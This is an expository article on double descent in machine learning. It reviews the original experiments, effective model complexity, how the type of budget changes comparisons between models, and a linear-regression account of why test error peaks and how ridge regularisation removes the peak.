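# Double descent under a fixed budget: what replications show about a network's capacity and how efficiently it is used

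## What do capacity, efficiency and a fixed budget mean?

Double descent is a pattern in which a machine-learning model's error on new examples falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows. The peak is near the size at which the model can only just fit its training data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the pattern in a December 2018 preprint of *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2019). It drew attention because textbooks taught that a model large enough to fit all its training data should predict badly, while people who built neural networks kept finding that larger ones worked better.

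### Training, testing and the U-shaped curve

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each. Experimenters often enlarge a network by widening it, which increases the parameter count faster than the width. The parameters belong to the connections between neighbouring layers, and doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples those connections.

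Training starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps. Each step uses a small batch of labelled examples to move the model's outputs closer to the labels. An epoch is one pass through the training data. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) used 128 examples per step, so an epoch over 50,000 images took about 390 steps. Training error is the model's error on the examples it trained on. Test error is its error on examples kept out of training, and a model with low test error generalises well. Overfitting occurs when training error keeps falling while test error rises.

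In the classical account, test error plotted against model size forms a U. If we fitted the same kind of model to many training sets drawn from the same source, bias would be how far the average fit lies from the truth, and variance would be how much the fits scatter around that average. For squared error, expected test error is the squared bias plus the variance plus noise that no model could predict. A straight line fitted to a wavy relation has high bias and low variance, because it misses the waves in much the same way every time. A very flexible curve follows the waves but also the random quirks of each sample, so it has low bias and high variance. On this account, increasing model size lowers bias and raises variance, so test error should be lowest at some intermediate size.

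Large neural networks did not behave like this. Many reached zero training error and still predicted well. Error can still be decomposed into bias and variance, but variance does not have to keep growing with model size, as had been assumed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes double descent largely to variance, which can become very large near the point of exact fit and shrink again in bigger models. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls "trade-off" a misnomer because some models, such as averages of several separately trained ones, can have both low bias and low variance.

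### The interpolation threshold

The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model can just fit its training set with near-zero error. For example, a straight line has two coefficients and can pass through any two points, and a parabola has three and can pass through any three. When a polynomial has as many coefficients as there are data points, exactly one choice of coefficients makes it pass through all of them.

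In a larger example, *Double Descent* (Trefethen, 2026) fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100 to the smooth, step-shaped function tanh(10x), sampled at 51 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The fit first improves as the degree rises, then gets worse. At degree 50 the polynomial has 51 coefficients, one for each sample. It passes through every sample exactly, but swings so widely between them near the ends of the interval that its largest error exceeds ten million, even though the function's values stay between −1 and 1. The error then falls again until about degree 58, though it never reaches zero.

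Beyond degree 50 the polynomial is over-parameterised, so infinitely many choices of coefficients make it pass through all 51 points. The software needs a further rule to choose among them, and here it picks one close to the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Beyond the threshold, the result therefore depends on this rule as well as on the number of coefficients.

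Trefethen traces the left half of this curve to 1901 and the right half to the 1970s, and asks whether anyone had put the two together before 2019. Researchers in a neighbouring field had come close. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Loog, Viering and colleagues point to Vallet and colleagues, who saw the peak in 1989 when they varied the number of examples, but not the model, using simple linear classifiers on artificial data. Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical result in 1990, and in 2000 Duin plotted error against model size on real data and got curves quite similar to those of 2018. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that minimises a different loss, showed no peak in Duin's plots. The older literature called the effect "peaking". *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reserves that word for peaks against the number of examples, and distinguishes it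 from model-wise double descent (against size) and epoch-wise double descent (against training time). Belkin and colleagues added the general claim, with evidence from two-layer networks and random forests.

### Why experimenters spoil the labels

Many double-descent experiments add label noise by deliberately replacing some training labels with wrong ones. In the version of Nakkiran and colleagues, 20% label noise means that each training image keeps its correct label with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets a random incorrect one, which stays the same throughout training. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, instead replace a fifth of the labels with random draws from all ten classes. About a tenth of those draws match the correct label by chance, so only about 18% of the labels end up wrong. The difference is small but relevant when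 comparing peak heights.

Label noise makes the peak in test error easier to see. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Nakkiran and colleagues found only a plateau with clean labels, and it grew into a peak as they added noise. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports an effect in the same direction at 10% and 20% noise. In that study the peak also moved towards larger models, since wrong labels are harder to fit and the threshold therefore comes at a larger model size. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports no peak for plain fully connected networks on MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, with clean labels.

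Nakkiran and colleagues treat label noise as a proxy for harder data, where the model family matches the true pattern poorly, so they don't think double descent is an artefact of bad labels. They support this with a thought experiment. If the wrong labels followed a fixed rule too intricate for the network to learn, nothing in the task would be random and an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy, yet they would expect exactly the same peak. Trefethen's polynomials support their view on a small scale, because the 51 sampled values contain no noise. Nakkiran and colleagues also saw a peak with clean labels on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. Still, a peak that appears only when a fifth of the labels are corrupted is weaker evidence about ordinary training than a peak on clean data.

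### Two senses of capacity

Capacity is how much a model could fit. Belkin and colleagues equate it with the number of parameters, which is easy to count and gives some indication of what a network can represent in principle. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can represent any labelling of *n* examples, where *d* is the number of values in each input. For 50,000 grey-scale images of 1,024 pixels, that comes to 101,024 weights. A small five-layer image network in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments has about 1.56 million.

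But the proof establishes only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Capacity therefore has a second sense, the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with near-zero training error. Nakkiran and colleagues call this the effective model complexity (EMC). It depends on the architecture, the data and the training method. Training for longer raises it even when the parameter count is fixed, and noisy labels lower it.

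In linear regression on arbitrary labels, the number of examples a model can fit equals its number of parameters, which is perhaps why people treat the two as interchangeable. For neural networks, however, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* that standard training often stops at solutions that can fit far fewer examples than the network has parameters. A parameter count can also understate how many points a model can fit. The curve *a* sin(*bx*) has only two parameters, but with suitably large *a* and *b* it can come as close as we like to almost any set of points.

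### Efficiency

Efficiency here means how well a training procedure uses a given capacity. One measure is the number of examples fitted per parameter, so a network with 100,000 parameters that can fit 20,000 examples scores 0.2. The other is test error when procedures are compared at the same budget. A procedure that does well on one measure may not do well on the other.

Experiments with weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, suggest that a network can fit fewer examples and still predict better. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that weight decay reduces the number of examples an image network can fit. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that about thirty times the usual weight decay lowers the test error of large language models when text is scarce. The comparison is loose because the networks and tasks differ.

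### Three budgets

A fixed budget is a limit that stays the same across the models being compared. It can limit the number of parameters (for instance, because the finished model has to fit in a device's memory), the number of training steps, the total training computation or the amount of data. A step takes more computation in a wide network than in a narrow one, so networks trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. Nakkiran and colleagues gave networks of every size the same long training run, so their larger networks used more computation.

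The choice makes a large difference for two language models from Kim and colleagues. One has 600 million parameters and the other 1.4 billion, and both were trained on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

- **Data fixed, computation free.** With weight decay tuned for each size, the larger model has the lower test error. With the standard weight decay the order flips and the smaller model wins, even after tuning of the learning rate and the number of epochs.
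- **Computation fixed.** A pass through the text costs the larger model about 2.3 times as much. Both models did best with eight epochs once weight decay was tuned; the computation that buys the smaller model eight buys the larger one fewer than three and a half. The larger model could easily lose its lead.
- **Parameters fixed.** Under a cap of one billion, the smaller model wins because the larger one is not allowed. Even then the cap leaves open how to spend the parameters. Kim and colleagues argue that two models of 300 million, with their predictions averaged, can be a better use of them than one model of 600 million.

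The computation case is a calculation, but experiments have also found reversals. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared variants of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters at every layer, so it has few parameters but does a lot of arithmetic with each one. The Switch Transformer stores many alternative blocks and sends each input through only a small part of them. The Universal Transformer performs better than the Switch Transformer relative to its parameter count, but worse relative to the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The choice between making a small image transformer deeper or wider also depended on the measure used.

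The size of a training budget matters as well as its kind. Dehghani and colleagues reproduce a result in which a large image network on a short training schedule does better at first than the same network on a long schedule, but finishes well below it. Someone who stopped the comparison early would therefore pick the worse schedule.

### Does a larger network represent more, or does training find something better in it?

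A larger network may have lower test error than a smaller one because it can represent patterns that the smaller one cannot. It is also possible that the smaller network can represent an equally good solution, but training finds one only in the larger network.

The plain version of the capacity explanation does not work well past the interpolation threshold, because all the models there already fit the training data perfectly and extra capacity cannot improve the fit. Belkin and colleagues offer a subtler version, in which a richer family of functions contains smoother ones that pass through the same points, and the selection rule favours those. This version depends on both capacity and training, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Wilson also gives a mixed account, in which adding parameters makes a network more flexible and strengthens its bias towards simple solutions. As late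 as November 2026, Cheng and Spiegel described the cause of double descent in modern networks as not well understood.

Capacity and efficiency can be separated by holding capacity fixed and changing only how the model is fitted. Wilson compares two polynomials of degree 15, each with sixteen coefficients. One has a penalty that grows with the power of *x*, so it uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Across three test problems and a range of training-set sizes, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both the unpenalised one and a polynomial of degree 2. The parameter count cannot explain the gap between the two degree-15 polynomials, because it is the same for both. This separation is harder to make in neural networks, because changing the width usually changes both what the network can represent and which solution training finds.

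## What did the original double-descent experiments report?

Later researchers tried to repeat the experiments in two papers from 2019. Belkin and colleagues plotted test error against size for fairly simple models, using a few thousand training examples at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the same curve in the larger image and translation networks then in use. They also stated a general hypothesis in terms of effective model complexity (EMC) instead of the parameter count.

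### Random features on 10,000 digits

The clearest curve that Belkin and colleagues report comes from a model that only just counts as a neural network. It has two layers, but random numbers fill the first and training never changes them. This first layer turns an input *x* into *N* random Fourier features, each of which is a wave with a random direction and frequency. The second layer adds up the features, giving each its own weight:

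*h*(*x*) = Σₖ *a*ₖ exp(*i*⟨*v*ₖ, *x*⟩), with *k* running from 1 to *N*.

The vectors *v*ₖ are random, and training sets only the weights *a*ₖ. With squared error as the loss, this is linear regression, which a computer can solve exactly, so the results don't depend on how long training ran. When *N* exceeded the number of examples, Belkin and colleagues used the minimum-norm solution.

They fitted this model to 10,000 MNIST digits. Test error first followed the classical U-shaped curve, then rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, one for each training example. At the peak, the model could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U. A kernel machine, which directly computes the limit of infinitely many features, did better than the model with any finite number of them.

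The peak also came where the number of features equalled the number of examples for 10,000-example subsets of four other datasets: CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, recorded speech and newsgroup posts. A second kind of random feature gave very similar curves on the digits and the house numbers. Belkin and colleagues also fitted waves to points on a circle, an artificial problem they repeated 20 times at each of several sample sizes between 64 and 2,048. The peak came at the same point, with or without noise in the data.

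These are the best-controlled runs in the paper because only one quantity varies and the solver finds the exact solution at every size. However, they differ greatly from ordinary practice, where training changes every layer.

### A small trained network

For a network with both layers trained, Belkin and colleagues used 4,000 MNIST digits and a single hidden layer of *H* units. Each hidden unit has one weight for each of the *d* = 784 pixels plus a constant term, and each of the *K* = 10 outputs has one weight for each hidden unit plus a constant term. The total number of parameters is therefore

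(*d* + 1)*H* + (*H* + 1)*K* = 785*H* + 10*H* + 10 = 795*H* + 10.

In the experiments, the interpolation threshold appeared at about the number of examples times the number of classes, which is 40,000 here. Each digit comes with ten target numbers, a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for each of the others, so the network has to match 40,000 numbers for 4,000 digits. Setting 795*H* + 10 equal to 40,000 gives *H* ≈ 50.3, so the peak occurs at about 50 hidden units, a very small network even by 2019 standards. The random-feature result follows the same rule, since each feature has one weight per class and 10,000 features therefore have 100,000 weights.

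Belkin and colleagues trained each network for up to 6,000 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps using small batches of data. They repeated each run five times and averaged the results. Networks below the threshold started from the trained weights of a smaller network instead of random ones, and their training could stop early if they classified every training digit correctly. The resulting curve had roughly the same shape as the random-features curve. A second experiment, on cat and dog pictures shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, gave a similar curve.

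Belkin and colleagues then applied the rule to ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in a thousand classes. The rule implies that a network would need roughly a billion parameters to fit ImageNet. Many networks used on ImageNet were smaller, so the researchers judged the classical U-shaped curve to be the better guide there.

The rule has not held up well in general. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports a network that classified all of its 10,000 training digits correctly with 27,562 parameters. The rule, which multiplies examples by classes, gives 100,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because picking the right class is easier than matching all ten target numbers. Still, the rule's figure is more than three times the network's actual size, which makes the ImageNet estimate look doubtful.

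### Forests and boosting

Belkin and colleagues also tried models built from decision trees, to show that the curve was not peculiar to neural networks. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions into end points called leaves, each of which holds one prediction. A random forest averages many such trees. On 10,000 digits, they gave the trees more leaves until the trees could fit the training set, then added more trees. They also tested L2-boosting, which adds small trees one after another so that each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. They first increased the number of trees and then averaged several boosted forests.

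Test error fell a second time in both cases. But the horizontal axis switches from one quantity to another partway along, so these curves are weaker evidence about the effect of size than the random-feature curves.

### Larger image and translation networks

Nakkiran and colleagues tested three families of network. Two are convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image. Their width is the number of filters in a layer. The simpler family has five layers, four of them convolutional with widths *k*, 2*k*, 4*k* and 8*k*. The other is ResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Its four stages have the same pattern of widths, and *k* = 64 gives the standard version. The third family consists of six-layer transformers for translation, which the researchers enlarged by lengthening the list of numbers that represents each token.

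The original experiments used very long training runs. The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs, or about 1.6 million steps at roughly 390 steps per epoch, with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. Runs with plain SGD took 500,000 steps, or nearly 1,300 epochs on the full CIFAR-10 training set, and the transformers trained for 80,000 steps. None of the runs used settings tuned to the size of the network. Unless otherwise stated, the image networks had no weight decay and no dropout (switching off random units during training). Label noise ranged from none to 20%.

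The table below gives their main results. Data augmentation means training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, and a plateau is a range of sizes over which test error stops improving.

| Task and network | Label noise | Peak as size grows? | Peak during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, Adam | 0% | No, a plateau | No |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, Adam | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
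| CIFAR-10, 5-layer CNN, SGD | 0% | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, 5-layer CNN, SGD | 10% and 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 5-layer CNN, Adam, no augmentation | 0% | Yes | Not reported |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18, Adam | 0% | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18, Adam | 10% and 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, 5-layer CNN, SGD | 0% | Yes | No |
| Translation, transformer | 0% | Yes | No |

With clean labels, both kinds of image network had a peak on CIFAR-100, and transformers had one on German-to-English and English-to-French translation. On clean CIFAR-10, whether a peak appeared depended on the optimiser as well as the data. The 5-layer CNNs had one with Adam but not with SGD.

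Without label noise, though, the peak was smaller and "easy to miss," according to a summary of the results by OpenAI, where some of the team worked.

There was also a peak with clean labels in adversarial training, where the network learns from images altered to fool it. This peak was in the error on altered test images.

### Effective model complexity, formally

In the random-feature model, the interpolation threshold occurs at a known number of features. For deep networks there is no such known number, so Nakkiran and colleagues located the threshold using effective model complexity (EMC), which they defined for a whole training procedure.

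Let *T* be a training procedure, meaning anything that takes a labelled training set *S* and returns a trained model *T*(*S*). The architecture, the optimiser and the number of steps are all part of *T*. Let *D* be the source of the examples and ε a small tolerance. The effective model complexity is

EMC(*T*) = max { *n* : E[Error_S(*T*(*S*))] ≤ ε },

where *S* contains *n* examples drawn from *D*, Error_S is the error on those same examples, and E is the average over many such draws. To measure it directly, we would pick a value of *n*, draw several training sets of that size, train on each and average the training errors. The EMC is the largest *n* for which that average stays within the tolerance.

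Their generalised double-descent hypothesis compares the EMC with the number of training examples, *n*:

- If the EMC is sufficiently smaller than *n*, any change to the procedure that raises it will lower test error.
- If the EMC is sufficiently larger than *n*, any change that raises it will also lower test error.
- If the EMC is close to *n*, a change that raises it may lower test error or raise it.

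The change could be a wider network or a longer training run. In a preliminary experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues varied only the weight decay on a ResNet18 and got a curve much like the one they got by varying model size. For random Fourier features, the EMC is the number of features, so the peak that Belkin and colleagues found at 10,000 features is a special case.

Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal. They set its tolerance at 0.1 by hand because they had no principled way to choose it. In image classification, a procedure can therefore get one training example in ten wrong and still count as fitting the training set. If a fifth of the labels are corrupted, a network could leave half of the corrupted ones unfitted and still meet that standard. They also did not define "sufficiently" smaller or larger. The width of the critical region around the threshold depends on the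 data and the training procedure in ways they said they did not yet fully understand.

The hypothesis is hard to refute with a single curve because, inside the critical region, it is consistent with a peak, a plateau or a steady decline in test error. A rise in test error far from the threshold would contradict it, but nobody has specified how far from the threshold the rise must be.

Its prediction about location is easier to test, because anything that moves the threshold should move the peak too. Nakkiran and colleagues found that adding label noise, augmenting the images and enlarging the training set each made the data harder to fit and moved the peak towards larger networks. They also fitted random Fourier features to pictures of clothing, varying the number of features and the number of examples, and the peak stayed where the two numbers were equal.

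This is stronger support than any single curve. Label noise and augmentation leave the parameter count unchanged, so a theory based on parameter count alone cannot explain why the peak moves. Neither can older measures of complexity such as the VC dimension, which depends on the set of functions a model can represent and not on how training picks one of them.

### Training for longer

If longer training raises the EMC, a large enough network should cross the threshold during a single run. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In large networks, test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In networks too small to fit the training set,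 test error kept falling throughout training.

Double descent in large networks appeared with Adam, SGD and SGD with momentum, under three kinds of learning-rate schedule. In some runs with 10% label noise, the final test error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping when test error began to rise would have produced a worse model. These runs are evidence against a common earlier view that training has a learning phase followed by a final overfitting phase.

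But the peak during training depends much more on label noise than the peak as size grows does. In the table above, no clean-label setting has a peak during training, not even the CIFAR-100 and translation settings that have one as size grows. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) reproduced an epoch-wise double descent with label noise and found that it disappeared without the noise. They regard it as a product of a non-standard training recipe.

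Size also matters, and fitting the training set may not be enough to produce a second descent. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise. Only the largest had a second descent, although all three ended up fitting the training labels about equally well. This result is consistent with the hypothesis if the two smaller networks were still inside the critical region, but we can't check that without knowing how wide the region is.

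### When more data makes a model worse

The comparison between EMC and *n* can also change because the training set grows. If the network and its training stay the same, a network that could comfortably fit the smaller set may only just be able to fit the larger one. Nakkiran and colleagues call the result sample-wise non-monotonicity, meaning that test error does not always fall as examples are added.

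"Deep Double Descent" reports that training on more data can make a model worse. Its main example uses transformers translating German to English, with no added label noise. The researchers trained models of many sizes on 4,000 samples and again on 18,000. The larger training set lowered the test-error curve overall but also moved its peak towards larger models. At some intermediate sizes, the shift in the peak outweighed the overall improvement, and the model trained on more data did worse. The effect was milder in 5-layer CNNs on CIFAR-10, where, for a range of model sizes, training on four times as many images brought no improvement.

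The effect is not special to deep networks. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, worked it out for a linear model with *d* coefficients and *n* examples, where the labels contain random noise of variance σ² and β is the vector of true coefficients. When *n* is less than *d*, the minimum-norm solution has an expected test error, above the unavoidable noise, of approximately

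(1 − *n*/*d*)‖β‖² + σ² *n*/(*d* − *n*).

The first term is error from the part of the true pattern that the examples do not cover, and it shrinks steadily as data are added. The second term comes from fitting the noise and grows without limit as *n* approaches *d*. Once *n* is larger than *d*, the first term is zero and the error is about σ²*d*/(*n* − *d*), which falls with each added example.

Nakkiran's illustration has 1,000 coefficients, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.1. The formulas give an error of 0.51 with 500 examples and 0.19 with 900, which is the low point before the peak. With 990 examples the error is about 1.0, no better than predicting zero every time. It then falls to 0.10 with 1,100 examples and 0.01 with 2,000.

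Some earlier researchers would have expected these results. Loog and colleagues note that physicists studying learning often plotted error against the ratio of examples to parameters. Adding examples and removing parameters both raise this ratio, so if error peaks as the number of examples changes, we should expect it to peak as the number of parameters changes too.

In the translation example, more data hurt performance only within a band of model sizes and helped as usual outside it, so the practical importance is easy to overstate. The consequences for theory are broader. Nakkiran and colleagues point out in a blog post that the results rule out some natural conjectures, such as the idea that making a network one unit wider or giving it one more training example never makes it perform worse.

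### What hides the peak

Both papers had to explain why people who routinely trained networks had not run into this peak. Part of the answer is early stopping, the common practice of ending training once error on held-out data stops improving. A network whose training stops before it has fitted its training set never reaches the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of their effects vanished when they evaluated each model at its best point in training. In the translation experiment, the larger training set was then better at every model size. They never saw more data hurt performance under this kind of stopping, although they knew of no reason why it couldn't.

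Regularisation, which covers weight decay and other ways of discouraging extreme fits, also weakens the peak. Belkin and colleagues say it can prevent a perfect fit and change a model's effective capacity. In their boosting runs, the curve became less distinct when they shrank each tree's contribution more. But Nakkiran and colleagues still saw a peak in 5-layer CNNs with weight decay and noisy labels.

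Whether a penalty removes the peak seems to depend on its strength. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that in certain linear models a well-chosen penalty on squared coefficients removes the peak, both as the model grows and as the data grow. In the thousand-coefficient example above, the right penalty strength is *d*σ²/‖β‖² = 10. Their proof assumes inputs that vary equally in every direction, and they constructed a different case in which more data makes the model worse even with the best penalty. Their experiments suggest that tuning the penalty also helps in CNNs, but they have no proof for networks.

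A researcher can also miss the peak by trying too few sizes. Belkin and colleagues warn that it occupies a narrow range of parameter counts, and that skipping this range gives the impression that larger networks are simply better. In their own small network, going from 32 hidden units to 64 raises the parameter count from 25,450 to 50,890 and skips the threshold at about 50 units. Many experimenters double the width at each step like this. The widths in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* double from 8 to 1,024, and test accuracy on digits rises from 89.7% to about 97% with no sign of a peak. There may have been none, as the labels were clean, but a narrow one could have fallen between two of the widths.

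Poor optimisation can have a similar effect. Belkin and colleagues noted that small networks are sensitive to their starting weights, and the resulting scatter in test error can mask the curve. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) adds that low learning rates and large batches often shrink or remove the peak, because the training error then stays too high. If someone repeats the experiments with less computing power and finds no peak, the training run may only have been too short.

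Most of these conditions are normal in practice. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that we should no longer expect double descent with appropriate regularisation, including early stopping, and that this may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it. The main exception in the original experiments is the ResNet18 family on CIFAR-100, where Nakkiran and colleagues still found a peak with clean labels and every network stopped at its best point in training.

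## Why does test error peak and then fall as a model grows?

Test error peaks even in linear regression, where we can follow every step of the arithmetic. The clearest early curve, from random features on handwritten digits, also came from linear regression. The error peaks because fitting the training data involves dividing noise by certain numbers, some of which are close to zero when the model can only just fit the data.

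### Dividing noise by a small number

Suppose a single training example has one feature *x* and label *y* = *bx* + *e*, where *b* is the coefficient we want and *e* is noise. The only coefficient that fits the example exactly is *y*/*x*, which equals *b* + *e*/*x*. If *x* is 0.01, noise of 0.1 produces an error of 10 in the coefficient.

If the example instead has *p* features, each with its own coefficient, many choices of coefficients fit it exactly. The minimum-norm solution sets the *j*th coefficient to *xⱼy*/(*x*₁² + … + *xₚ*²). The squared error that noise adds to the coefficients is now *e*² divided by that sum of squares. The sum is tiny only if all the features are near zero at once, which becomes less likely with each added feature. If the features are independent and standard normal, the average of one over the sum is 1/(*p* − 2) for three or more features and infinite for one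 or two.

As features are added, the fit picks up less noise but also misses more of the signal. The minimum-norm coefficients always point in the same direction as the example's features, so they can recover only the part of the true coefficients that lies in that direction. On average, that part accounts for 1/*p* of the true coefficients' squared length.

We can put the features of *n* examples in a matrix, with one row per example. Its singular value decomposition splits the regression into separate one-dimensional problems like the first one. Each has a direction and a singular value γ, which measures how strongly the training examples vary in that direction. Least squares divides by γ to estimate the coefficient for that direction. Noise of variance *s* therefore adds a squared error of *s*/γ², so one very small singular value is enough to ruin the fit.

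With *n* examples and *p* independent standard normal features, the singular values of the feature matrix lie roughly between the difference and the sum of √*n* and √*p*. For 100 examples, the smallest singular value is about 5.5 with 20 features, 0.51 with 90, and 22 with 1,000. The noise variance in the worst direction is multiplied by the inverse square of that value, which is about 0.03 with 20 features, 3.8 with 90, and 0.002 with 1,000.

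Geometry also helps explain why test error peaks when *n* and *p* are nearly equal. Take one example's features and remove everything they share with the other *n* − 1 examples. What remains can vary in *p* − *n* + 1 directions, and the fit has to use this remainder to match that example's label. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, there are 901 such directions. When *p* equals *n*, there is only one, so the fit again divides by a single number that may be close to zero.

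Gradient descent arrives at the minimum-norm solution without an explicit rule, for a reason Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recall in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. If all coefficients start at zero, each step adds some combination of the training examples' features, so the coefficients stay in the space those examples span. The only exact fit in that space is the one with minimum norm. This solution uses at most *n* of the *p* possible directions, so some researchers read it as a form of dimensionality reduction.

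### An exact formula

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the expected test error for any number of examples and features. In their model, the label is a linear function of many independent standard normal features, plus noise of variance *s*. The regression uses only *p* of the features. Let *A* be the sum of the squared true coefficients on the features it uses, and *B* the same sum for those it leaves out. The expected squared error on a new example is

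(*B* + *s*)(1 + *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1)) when *p* is at most *n* − 2, and

*A*(1 − *n*/*p*) + (*B* + *s*)(1 + *n*/(*p* − *n* − 1)) when *p* is at least *n* + 2.

In between, the expected error is infinite. Any one training set still gives a finite error, but a few sets give errors so large that the average over all sets diverges. Breiman and Freedman derived the first line in 1983 but did not consider *p* > *n*, so their curve had no second descent.

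When *B* is zero, this is close to Nakkiran's formula for test error as examples are added. The main difference is the 1 in each bracket, which stands for noise in the new example. The fraction next to it is training noise divided by the singular values.

*B* and *s* always appear together because the omitted features vary independently of the ones in use, so their effect acts as noise in the regression. Even in clean data, where *s* = 0, the error therefore blows up near *p* = *n* if the model leaves out something that matters. Trefethen's noiseless polynomials peaked for a similar reason, since no polynomial of those degrees matches the step-shaped function exactly. If *B* and *s* are both zero, the peak disappears because there is nothing to amplify. The formula also supports the view in *Deep Double Descent* that label noise is a stand-in for a poor match between model and data.

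### Same peak, different winner

The table gives the formula's results for two cases, both with 100 training examples, 1,000 available features, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. In the first, the signal is spread evenly over all 1,000 features. In the second, the first 20 features carry all of it, and the model adds features in that order. For comparison, a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.25.

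| Features used | Signal spread evenly | Signal in the first 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 90 | 12.8 | 2.75 |
| 110 | 13.8 | 3.12 |
| 200 | 2.21 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Both curves peak near 100 features and then fall a long way. But the largest model has lower error than the 20-feature model only when the signal is spread evenly. When the first 20 features contain the signal, the 20-feature model has about a quarter of the largest model's error. The two columns end at the same number because, once the model uses every feature, the error depends only on the total signal.

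A second descent does not by itself mean that the biggest model is best. In the right-hand column, the error rises again after about 200 features, when the noise has mostly subsided but the missed signal is still growing.

The lowest error in the left-hand column, 1.18, is only a little better than the 1.25 from predicting zero, and the model needs about 676 features to get below 1.25. With 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum-norm solution can recover only about a tenth of the signal. Most of the second descent here reverses the rise in error near the threshold.

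Belkin, Hsu and Xu draw a similar contrast between choosing features at random and choosing them "presciently", with the most useful first. They consider a case with 40 training examples, 100 features that gradually decline in usefulness, and very little noise. With random choice, their formula gives the lowest error, about 0.67, when the model uses all 100 features. With prescient choice, the best model uses 14 features and has an error of about 0.12. They suggest that scientific work with carefully chosen variables is closer to the prescient case, and that image and speech recognition, with many individually weak features, is closer to the random one.

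### How ridge regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the training error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Weight decay in neural networks, including language models, is the same kind of penalty. In a direction with singular value γ, ridge multiplies the data by γ/(γ² + λ), whereas least squares multiplies it by 1/γ. The ridge factor is at most 1/(2√λ), however small γ is, so no direction can amplify the noise without limit.

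When the first 20 features carry the signal, the model with 90 features has a smallest singular value of about 0.5, so least squares multiplies the noise in that direction by almost 2. With λ = 22.5, ridge multiplies it by about 0.02. But ridge also shrinks the true coefficients, especially in directions where the examples provide little information about them.

That value of λ, 22.5, is the best for this model. Nakkiran and colleagues proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that the best λ is the number of features (here 90) times the noise variance (0.25), divided by the signal (1). When the model leaves out some of the signal, the omitted part counts as noise.

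A formula from Hastie and colleagues gives the error with the best penalty when *n* and *p* are both large, and it is accurate enough for our example. With the signal spread evenly, the error is 1.25 at 20 features, 1.24 at both 90 and 110, and 1.17 at 1,000. The peak is gone, and larger models are never worse. But at the smaller sizes the best penalty is so heavy (1,160 at 90 features) that the model predicts values close to zero.

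When only the first 20 features carry signal, the errors at 20, 90, 110, 200 and 1,000 features are 0.31, 0.60, 0.68, 0.89 and 1.17. Again there is no peak, but the error keeps rising beyond 20 features, much as the classical account would predict. This doesn't contradict the proof by Nakkiran and colleagues that, with the best penalty, a larger model is never worse on average. They assume that each model is fitted to a random projection of the inputs, so a larger model always gains some signal. In our second case, each feature after the twentieth adds a parameter to estimate but no signal.

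In practice, nobody knows the signal or the noise variance, but leave-one-out cross-validation can choose a penalty without them. It tests each candidate penalty by repeatedly fitting the model to all but one of the examples and predicting the one left out. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for independent features, the chosen penalty does as well as the best one when the data set is large.

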